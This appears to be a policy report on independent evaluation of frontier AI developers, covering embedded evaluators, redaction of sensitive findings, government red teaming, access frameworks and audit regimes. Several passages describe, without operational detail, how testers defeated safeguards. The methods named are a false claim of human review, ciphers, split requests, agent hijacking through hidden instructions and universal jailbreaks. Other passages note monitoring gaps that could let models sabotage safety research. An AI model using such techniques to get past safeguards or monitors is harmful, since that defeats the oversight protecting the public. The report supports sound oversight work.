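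| What terms apply? | Terms agreed in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection | A contract that separates the team from the rest of METR | Separate agreements, with staff screening and cooling-off periods |
| What can they publish? | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | Analysis that Anthropic cannot veto | Reports subject to redaction |
| Where do unresolved concerns go? | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and in some cases the government | METR can disagree publicly | Transluce can go to executives and the board's committee |

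Evaluators who stay longer are more likely to be present when a serious problem arises. A problem that arose on a random day of the year would have about a 12% chance of falling within Transluce's six weeks and about a 33% chance of falling within Apollo's four months. Evaluators can also study records of earlier events, so these figures understate their chances of finding it. But records can disappear, as the agents' first message board did at OpenAI.

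GovAI accepts that some developers may not be ready for continuous assessment. In the meantime, it recommends periodic reviews of flexible length, with further visits after serious incidents, but it does not consider this equivalent to continuous assessment. OpenAI's pilots fit that interim model fairly well, provided that the longer arrangements follow.

### The first results

OpenAI's pilots were too new to judge in early December. At Anthropic, METR had reviewed several risk reports since October 2025. In October and November 2026, it published three more assessments that drew on the company's private material, though it had agreed to at least one of them before the October terms.

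That review, published on 20 October, covered the part of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment. As 春夏冬 recounts, METR agreed that, on 15 July, the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR also doubted that the company's methods would have reliably revealed a high risk if there had been one.

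METR based part of this judgement on the private version of the report, which described real cases of worrying behaviour and how the monitoring had responded. Those cases persuaded METR that two routes to sabotaging safety research were more dangerous, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. METR urged Anthropic to publish four of the withheld facts.

On 5 November, METR published the larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to AP (2026), the main finding was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports more precisely that most of the METR staff involved thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks.

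The study also showed that a public statement can be accurate and still mislead. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private report was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. At that rate, a year's work takes about 185 days, only three days longer than at a factor of 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. An evaluator who could only send questions to Claude would not have discovered how close the private estimate was to 2.

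In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can check little of the reasoning behind the main study. Anthropic let METR state its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since competitors could use a detailed account of how one company doubled its speed. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were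 both very uncertain about how to combine it.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November study, a broader right than the one it had described on 15 October. It could have blocked publication of the misalignment review entirely, but it redacted nothing and changed no conclusions. The subject of a study may therefore affect what the public sees as much as the contract does, since an account of weak safeguards embarrasses a company, while an account of faster research may also help its rivals.

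## Handling dangerous and secret information in outside testing

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence in METR's November study to keep the information from competitors. It also forbids bounty hunters to describe a biological jailbreak, presumably mainly to protect the public. A leak would hurt different people in each case, and the information needs to stay secret for different lengths of time.

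### Four kinds of sensitive information

| Kind | Who suffers if it leaks | How long it stays sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that helps someone cause harm, such as a way past a hard step in making a weapon | Anyone the weapon could reach | Often decades, until a good defence exists or the knowledge is common |
| Unrepaired flaws, such as a working jailbreak | Users, and people whom attackers could harm through the model | Until a repair works everywhere, which may take a day or never happen |
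| Model weights and trade secrets | The developer and, in the case of weights, the public | Until rivals or free models catch up, probably months or a few years |
| Users' private data | The people in the conversations | Often for the rest of their lives |

Dangerous knowledge is an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone do harm. Nobody can take it back once people have learned it. The same is true of private data such as medical histories, which, unlike passwords, cannot be changed after a leak. Evaluators can often avoid leaking private data by working without names or customer records.

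Anyone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so keeping the weights secret protects the public as well as the company. In 2023, after Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. How long stolen weights stay valuable depends on how soon comparable models are free to download. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open model V4 in April 2026, it estimated that it was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). If that estimate was right, someone who stole a leading model would have gained only a few months' advantage in general ability.

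One document can contain all four kinds. The record of a successful biological jailbreak might include the attacker's prompts, the model's dangerous answers, the scores from a secret filter and a customer's name. A company that withholds the whole record because of the answers also withholds facts it could safely share, such as how often the attack worked and whether the filter detected it. Reviewers therefore need to check such records passage by passage.

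### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. The factors include whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether defenders can find an effective remedy, and how easily that remedy can reach everyone at risk. The paper is about AI research in general, but the same considerations apply to the results of outside tests.

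Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers may well find the flaw on their own, engineers can usually write a patch, and customers can install it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers had taken this conclusion from computer security without checking that it applied to AI. An AI system can do harm by exploiting weaknesses in people and institutions, which nobody can patch. If a paper explains how to imitate voices convincingly, for example, no software update will make listeners better at recognising fakes.

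A small invented model makes the comparison easier. Let the risk be the share of attackers who know a method, multiplied by the chance that the method works:

risk = share who know × chance of success

Suppose 30% of attackers already know the method, 90% would know it after publication, and it works 80% of the time before any repair. If nobody reports the flaw, the risk is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%.

| What the tester found | Success rate after the best available repair | Risk after a private report | Risk after full publication |
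|---|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | 2% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| A jailbreak that the developer can only partly block | 40% | 12% | 36% |
| Weapons knowledge with no defence | 80% | 24% | 72% |

A private report is better in every row if the developer acts on it. The argument for full publication is that some developers won't act until they have to. With the software flaw, publication that forces a repair cuts the risk from 24% to 1.8%, so threatening to publish is useful even if the tester has to follow through. With the jailbreak, following through raises the risk from 24% to 36%, and would reduce it only if the repair brought the success rate below about 27%. If a deadline passes without such a repair, publishing a general warning is safer than publishing the full method, although attackers can still learn from the warning that a search is worthwhile.

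A flaw in a model can be easier to fix than a flaw in software, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, while a software company has to wait for its customers to install a patch. But if the developer has released the weights, it cannot fix the copies that people have already downloaded. Testers can often describe a jailbreak after it is fixed, but they may have to keep the dangerous answers it produced secret permanently, because fixing the model does not make those answers less dangerous.

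### Government testers and secret knowledge

A private tester who asks a model about nuclear weapons may not know whether the answer is right, and the facts needed to check it may be classified. Staff at the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, know those facts. They spent a year red teaming Claude in a secure environment, then worked with Anthropic on a classifier to detect dangerous conversations.

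The agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic's team, who used it to build a classifier. Testing the classifier was harder because the agency could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they used invented conversations. Anthropic generated hundreds of test prompts from the agency's examples and ran the classifier on them, and the agency checked the results.

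Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts concerned weapons. In real use such conversations are rare, so false alarms matter much more. If 10 in every 100,000 nuclear conversations were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would produce about 9 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. The test was probably too small to rule out a 1% false alarm rate. In a set of 300 prompts, about 80 would be harmless, and a classifier with that rate would have a 45% chance of flagging none of them.

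The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of Claude's traffic. It flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, which a second tool recognised as harmless by summarising several flagged conversations at once. It also caught Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running. The agency's experts can check which dangerous conversations the classifier misses, but the public cannot, because the list of signs has to stay private.

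The American and British institutes have done broader work on the safeguards of commercial models. In July 2025 CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new flaws but at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent through hidden instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

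The UK institute began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI gave it helpful-only models, unreleased versions of the safeguards, internal rules on biological misuse, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI retrained some of its classifiers, changed how it enforced its rules, and closed gaps that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. According to OpenAI, by the end of the testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings that would probably have gotten an ordinary user banned.

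Both institutes also tested Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, with access to unprotected models and to the classifiers' scores during testing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers could get past an early version by falsely stating that a human had reviewed the text. Other attacks used ciphers or split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because blocking only that attack would not have stopped similar ones.

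Most of what the public knows about these tests comes from the companies that the institutes tested. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) gives no findings and refers readers to the companies' posts. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same, though it adds that the work depended on non-public tools and details of the safeguards. The companies disclosed some unflattering facts, and they avoided helping attackers by waiting until they had repaired the flaws. But neither company published how many hours each successful attack had taken. The institutes must have known this roughly, and publishing it would have shown the public how strong the safeguards were without revealing a method.

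### The limits of government testing in 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which the UK institute considered the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. It could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI relied on safeguards to stop ordinary users from getting this kind of help, but the institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert red teaming. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that separate outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious hacking jailbreaks they had verified. But the institute could not verify that the final version worked.

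Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that no developer should decide alone whether a model is safe to release. He accepted that the repaired safeguards might be strong, and that OpenAI also monitored users and banned suspicious accounts.

A useful check need not have taken long. Suppose the institute's experts needed six hours on average to find a universal jailbreak in the earlier version, and their chance of success was the same in every hour. If the repair had changed nothing, there was only a 5% chance that they would find no jailbreak in 18 hours (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Two or three days of testing without a jailbreak would have been fair evidence that the repair had made a difference. It would not have shown that the model was safe, and the experts may have been lucky to find the earlier jailbreak in six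 hours. Still, a developer that gives an institute weeks with an early version could reserve a few days for the final one.

American testing has become more secretive. In May CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reports that it had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the Trump administration's priorities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), participating developers may have to give the government up to 30 days with a model that crosses a secret threshold before they release it to "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold and decides which models cross it.

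Soon afterwards, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, raised these reports with two senior White House officials. When the office published the letter, it added that using the country's public and private capacity to evaluate frontier AI would only become more critical. In August the administration finalised its voluntary hacking tests, but a White House official did not immediately tell reporters which measures the government would use or how it would report results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10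 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

CAISI still published some of its work. NIST's list of publications includes assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, open models that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August. Much of the government's work on American models, however, stayed secret.

Transformer reports that central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States worried about falling behind after Anthropic limited its Mythos model to American organisations and the UK institute. Restricting access to a model that is good at hacking keeps it from attackers, but also from people who could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

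### Matching access to the risk

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, convened a task force to work out what outside testing puts at risk. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and separate consultations with 39 experts in all. Their Access–Risk Matrix lists the kinds of access that a tester might have and rates how much each contributes to particular threats. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access. A selection of the ratings shows how uneven the risks are:

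| Access | Theft of the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending questions and reading answers | Medium | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium |

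Permission to change a model carries the greatest risk overall, because a malicious tester could insert a hidden fault that affects every later user. The high risk rating for exposure of evaluation results is also important, because a developer that guards its weights carefully may still email a list of every weakness testers found.

The ratings are expert judgements and do not measure how often leaks happen. Most of the paper's examples do not come from third-party evaluation. The paper leaves out government testers and open models, and Google supported the project. The matrix does not subtract existing risk. It gives question-and-answer access a high rating for getting past safeguards, but any customer of a released model already has that access, so giving it to an honest evaluator adds little risk. The extra risk comes from access to unreleased models or versions without safeguards.

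Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to give meaning to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define it. They believe that each level matches one of the standards mentioned in the Code:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
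| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as how well the filters perform | "The state of the art" | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | "More innovative" processes | A much larger jump, or a release that depends on the result |

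Actual arrangements can mix levels of access. The UK institute's work with OpenAI combined black-box tests of helpful-only models with detailed information about the safeguards. Depth of access is a poor guide to danger. Charnock and colleagues count helpful-only models as black-box access because the tester sees only the outputs, but those outputs could include weapons advice. A tester who sees the probability of each word in a harmless answer has deeper access but much less opportunity to hurt anyone. A developer should therefore consider what a tester could learn or do, as well as how far into the model the tester can see.

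The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time lets testers write new tests and repeat failed ones, but the model may change while they work. Testers with only five days can make little use of extra documents. A company worried about sharing documents could offer deeper access to the model instead, though this would not replace everything the documents contain.

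### Devices, remote access and vetting

Evaluators who work on a company's premises can use its computers, so the records never leave. The company can log what they open, and it can close their accounts on the last day. In March 2025 Tlaie and Farrell called on-site testing the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". Nineteen months later METR had desks and company hardware at Anthropic. However, a developer that controls the computer may be able to read the evaluator's secret tests.

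Remote access can protect both sides better. A tester might send an analysis to the developer's servers, which run it on the model and return only the result. Even results can leak secrets, though. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and structure from the probabilities it assigns to words. A secure enclave adds protection by processing data in a sealed part of a computer, where the tester cannot copy the weights and the developer cannot read the test questions. The tester also needs proof that the enclave contains the model the company will release, the assurance that was missing in the case of GPT-5.5.

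These tools are still awkward to use. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large computations. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops such tools, and this work may help make them practical.

Developers can vet testers by checking their identities and backgrounds, and governments can require security clearances for weapons work. This shuts out many capable people, including most foreigners, and an honest tester can still lose a password. In August 2025 Google reported that thieves had stolen login tokens from a chatbot company that many firms trusted, then used them to copy large amounts of those firms' customer data. Hurel and colleagues therefore recommend hardware security keys, accounts that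 expire automatically, and a security check of the evaluating organisation before it gets access. They make developers and evaluators jointly responsible for most of the procedures and contract terms.

### An invented biological finding

What testers learn about a model can be published in stages, with different people receiving different parts of a finding at different times. OpenAI used a related approach in 2019, when it released progressively larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, so that it could watch for misuse.

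A nonprofit might test an unreleased model and find that it can guide a novice past a step in making a biological weapon that experts had expected to stop most amateurs. The testers might discover this with a helpful-only version, then find a jailbreak that gets the same guidance from the version with safeguards. Black-box access is enough for both discoveries. With grey-box access, they could also see the filters' scores and work out why the filters had failed. With white-box access, they could check whether the developer had removed the knowledge or only trained the model not to reveal it.

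| When | The developer | A government institute | Other developers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The full finding, including prompts and answers | The same, through a secure channel | Nothing | Nothing |
| Week 1 | The institute's verdict on how serious the guidance is, without the classified reasons | Whether its experts think the guidance would work | The type of jailbreak, and a harmless version to try on their own models | Nothing |
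| Week 4, before release | The results of a new test on the final version | The same results | Whether the repair worked, and in general terms how | Nothing |
| Release day | A list of what remains unresolved | The complete report | The public report | The severity of the finding, the version tested, whether the repair held, and what testers could not check |
| Three months later | Any similar attacks that others have found | Reports from all affected developers | An update on related attacks | The general type of jailbreak, if repairs have held, and how many developers had the problem |
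| One year later | A review of what still needs protection | The same review | Any details now safe to share | More detail, or a reason for continued secrecy |

The institute learns of the finding on the first day because the nonprofit and the developer may both misjudge how dangerous the guidance is. The institute can give a verdict without explaining its reasons, much as the NNSA did with Anthropic's test results. Other developers hear about the finding before the public does because their models may have the same weakness. The harmless version might use the same trick to extract a made-up password protected by a similar filter, so the companies can look for the weakness without receiving weapons advice.

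This timetable depends on terms the parties must agree on before testing starts. A non-disclosure agreement that lets the nonprofit speak only to the developer would leave the institute and the other companies uninformed. The timetable also assumes that the developer won't release the model until the flaw is repaired. If it does, the nonprofit should be free to announce that a serious biological flaw remains, but should still withhold the prompts and answers.

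The public report should explain how each redaction affects the evidence. In the invented case, it might state that the testers removed 12 prompts and their answers because these could help someone make a weapon. It might add that readers therefore cannot check the severity rating, but that a government institute has read the full version and agrees with the rating. If the developer also removed the testers' success rate, the report should state this separately and explain that readers cannot tell how reliable the attack was. A single note that the developer had removed "sensitive information" would hide the difference between these two redactions.

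### Danger or embarrassment

Someone who wants to keep a passage secret should be able to explain who could misuse it and how. The prompts in the invented finding easily meet this standard, but the fact that a company gave its testers only four days does not, because knowing it wouldn't help an attacker much. It also helps to ask whether the company would hide the same kind of fact if it were flattering. A developer that has advertised its filter's high success rate has little excuse for withholding a later, lower rate as dangerous.

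Some information is both embarrassing to a company and dangerous to publish. METR urged Anthropic to publish four facts that made its monitoring look weaker, but describing what a monitor misses can also help someone evade it. In such cases the company could publish its overall judgement immediately and the details after improving the monitor. An expiry date on each redaction would make it harder to keep details secret after the reason for withholding them has passed.

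CAISI still publishes reports on Chinese models that anyone can download, so reports on a model's abilities can't always be too dangerous to publish. The administration may have better reasons for secrecy about unreleased American models, since a report could tell foreign governments what tools American agencies are about to receive. But the administration could explain those reasons without revealing the results. An unflattering report on an American company would also be politically awkward, which may be another reason for secrecy.

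Developers, evaluators and governments all have conflicts of interest. Developers have the most to lose from bad publicity, while evaluators gain attention from striking findings. The NSA defends American computer systems but also breaks into foreign ones, so it may prefer to keep some flaws secret. Transformer reports that the agency was apparently using Mythos. Mistakes are harder to correct when the evidence is secret. The Brennan Center (2026) called the government's ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5 "chaotic" and suggested it might preview how the new American policy would work.

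The Federation of American Scientists' article proposes that research centres funded by the US government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors between developers and the agencies. The centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. However, they do depend on the government, and the agencies would still make the final decision. The centres could catch an error in a classified test, but they would be less likely to challenge a government that wanted to hide a result.

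Who should decide what to withhold depends on the kind of information. Governments are best placed to judge weapons knowledge, because they can compare it with what is already secret. Developers should be able to delay publication of the details of an unrepaired flaw, but only for a fixed period that only someone else can extend. Users' data should stay out of reports unless the users agree. Disputes over trade secrets are the most open to abuse, because the company that claims the secret also benefits from withholding the information. These disputes should go to an independent reader who can see the full text and whom neither the company nor the evaluator can dismiss. Anthropic's agreement with METR leaves that decision to Anthropic.

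## What companies and governments do with outside findings

Outside testing makes AI safer only if somebody acts on the results. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, compares what outsiders reported about frontier models with what companies and governments said they did next. It finds that developers seldom document a response in public.

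### What the Belfer study counted

The researchers gathered 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They divided these into 1,120 findings and selected 211 that contained bad news about an identifiable model or developer and described a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own public safety frameworks. This standard is a good choice because a company can hardly dismiss a risk it has promised to watch for. But the selection leaves out cases such as the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within days because of user complaints rather than evaluation reports.

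Of the 211 findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For each of these, they looked for a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A mitigation counted only if it was proportionate to the risk and the company had publicly documented it and explicitly credited its source. They found no such mitigation for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%.

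A company may repair a flaw without announcing it, or announce the repair without saying who found the flaw. The study therefore measures how often companies account for their actions in public, which is different from how often they repair things. The two are related by a simple formula:

share of findings repaired = share with a credited public response ÷ share of repairs that companies credit publicly

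The first figure on the right is 25 out of 179, or 14%. Nobody outside the companies knows the second, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Share of repairs that companies credit publicly | Share of findings they must have repaired |
|---|---|
| All | 14% |
| Half | 28% |
| One in four | 56% |
| One in seven | 98% |

When an outsider has already published a flaw, a company's continued silence is weak evidence that it did nothing specific about the flaw. Companies gain good publicity by announcing that they have fixed a serious flaw, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after the British and American institutes tested their safeguards. But companies can also have innocent reasons for silence. A new model may fix many weaknesses at once, which makes it hard to say which report prompted which change. A detailed announcement can help attackers, and some companies may fear that admitting a flaw would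 help someone sue them.

Other features of the study could push the figure either way. The data omit flaws that outsiders reported privately and companies fixed before anyone wrote about them, which makes companies look worse than they are. Findings from the summer of 2026 also had only a few months to receive a response. But a documented repair counts as a response even if it doesn't work, which could make companies look better. Deciding what is proportionate also takes judgement, and Casper has a stake in the question because he co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for more outside scrutiny. Still, the overall picture would change only if his team had been very harsh. If a more generous reader accepted 30 of the 154 responses as adequate, 69% of the significant findings would still lack an adequate one.

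Documented use by governments was also low, with some use in policy for 40 of the 211 findings and binding action in only one of those cases. However, governments had little power to take binding action for most of the study period. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, the last month the study covers.

### How other industries force a reply

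The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI needs formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents but cannot order anyone to make changes. When it sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, however, the department must answer in writing within 90 days. The department may refuse if it gives its reasons, and the board publishes the exchange. A drug maker that wants the Food and Drug Administration to consider its side before the agency sends a warning letter normally has 15 working days to answer an inspector's objections.

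A similar rule for AI could leave readers to judge who is right about a finding. A developer could reply, for example, that a jailbreak is harmless because the information it reveals is already in textbooks. A developer that claimed to have fixed the flaw would have to say who had checked the fix. OpenAI's answer on the GPT-5.5 jailbreak would have looked incomplete under such a rule, because the UK institute that found the jailbreak could not verify the final version.

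### What a formal audit would add

An auditor could learn about repairs that a company never announces. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge developers by company policy, regulations and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction and encouragement of self-harm. The April 2025 update to ChatGPT would have fallen under the last category.

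Auditors would need the white-box and outside-the-box access described earlier, as well as interviews with staff. The company might show its most sensitive material to only some of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or use AI to summarise documents it cannot share. AI summaries proved unreliable in the Hugging Face investigation, and an auditor who could not see the original documents would be even less able to correct them.

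Audit conclusions would also expire. An auditor might approve a company's controls on the assumption that software monitors every AI agent the company runs internally. If the company later starts a project without the monitor, the approval should lapse automatically, and people should be able to find out before the next annual report. Brundage and colleagues would combine occasional deep reviews of what changes slowly, such as management, with automatic checks of products that change weekly.

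Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Take, as an invented example, a company's claim that it monitors all its internal agents:

| Level | What the auditor can establish | How an auditor might check the claim |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Test the monitor and read the company's list of where it runs |
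| AAL-2 | More about risk across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Sample the logs, read incident reports and ask on-call staff what they did about past alerts |
| AAL-3 | A still fuller picture, taking fewer assumptions for granted | Compare the logs with separate records of computing use, to find agents the monitor never saw |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | Establish that no agents run on undisclosed machines and that nobody has altered the records |

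Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026 and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. METR's work inside Anthropic since October probably comes closer to AAL-2 than anything that existed when they wrote.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. An auditor at these levels would need some record from outside the company, perhaps from the firm that supplies its computers. METR and Redwood had to rely only on records that OpenAI supplied.

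### Who pays the auditor

Developers currently either give evaluators access or commission and pay them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that the company controls the terms in both cases, and that the practice relies on the goodwill of a few firms. It also raises the concern that evaluations on companies' terms are becoming normal, and that people may come to see serving developers as the purpose of independent evaluation. The disputes of the autumn support the concern about control. Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. Aswad (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would produce meaningful oversight in the *Just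 Security* article *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Shopping around can get a company a pass it doesn't deserve even if every auditor is honest. Suppose that five auditors use different methods, and that each independently has a 20% chance of passing a company that should fail. If the company can get a private opinion from all five and hire the one it likes best, its chance of passing rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

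Brundage and colleagues say the search for other ways to pay auditors is urgent, but each alternative has a weakness. A levy on all developers, paid into a central fund, would stop companies from rewarding auditors for favourable reports. A trial with environmental auditors suggests that this makes audits more accurate, but somebody independent would have to run the fund. Governments could pay, but they might then prefer audits that embarrass foreign companies. Insurers have a direct interest in finding faults, but only those they might have to pay for, so Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly what AI insurance covers.

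Leicht argues that groups that sell evaluations and also campaign to make them compulsory are lobbying for their own income, however sincere they are. He suggests that evaluators become ordinary, less mission-driven businesses, while government institutes and civil society groups with no stake in the industry decide what to commission. This would make evaluators' motives clearer, but it might also drive away some of the people who are good at the work, since many of them joined because they are worried about AI.

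### The record of financial auditing

Financial auditing is the longest-running example of private firms checking powerful clients for the public's benefit. The clients choose and pay their auditors, and this arrangement has failed badly more than once. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts, and Andersen collapsed soon after. In 2002 Congress restricted the other services auditors may sell to their clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors.

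Oversight of auditors did not end audit failures. The German payments company Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. The auditing firm EY had approved the company's financial statements for about a decade, and Germany had a regulator for auditors at the time.

Brundage and colleagues nonetheless want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a nonprofit whose standards need final government approval, and it could penalize bad auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation. This is worth copying because reputation alone does too little to discipline auditors when readers of an AI audit may not find out for years that it was wrong.

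AI auditors would start from a weaker position than financial ones in at least two ways. Accountants have detailed rules for deciding whether a company has recorded a debt correctly, while AI evaluators still disagree about how to measure whether a model is deceptive. A financial auditor can also ask a client's bank to confirm how much money is in an account, but an AI auditor has no obvious third party who can confirm that a company has reported all its internal models.

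A clean financial audit gives reasonable assurance that a company's accounts are accurate, but a company with accurate accounts can still go bankrupt. Similarly, an audit may establish that an AI company followed its own safety rules even if those rules were poor.

### Duties and promises in December 2026

No American law yet in force requires a frontier developer to hire an outside evaluator. Illinois will be the first state to require this, in 2028. For now, European law comes closest to such a requirement, though the most specific European provisions are in a voluntary code.

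| Rule | Status | What it says about outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines since August 2026 | Developers may do the required tests themselves, but the Commission can appoint experts to examine a model |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Developers should use independent evaluators, with two exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers must disclose how they use outsiders, if they do |
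| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Standards for assessors and a register of auditors, but no duty to hire any |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | No duty to have an audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | An annual independent audit, from January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | A federal bill | Annual audits, and licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
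| White House Accord and embedded pilots | Voluntary | Whatever the company and the evaluator agree |

### The European rules

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate and adversarially test them. It does not require that outsiders do this. Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as doing their own tests. They also agree to give these evaluators "appropriate" access, a term that researchers have since tried to define.

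A signatory may do without outside evaluators if the new model is at least as safe as a model that has already been through the full process, or if the company looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call, and found none.

Both exceptions are sensible, but a developer could stretch either. Companies release small updates constantly, and a full outside evaluation of each would waste the time of a few hundred specialists. But the developer is the first to judge whether a new model is no more dangerous than the old one, and outsiders are most useful for checking that kind of judgement. Evaluators are also in short supply, but a company that offers unattractive terms will find it easier to report that nobody suitable was available.

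Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that do not sign, such as Meta, which refused in 2025, have to show compliance some other way.

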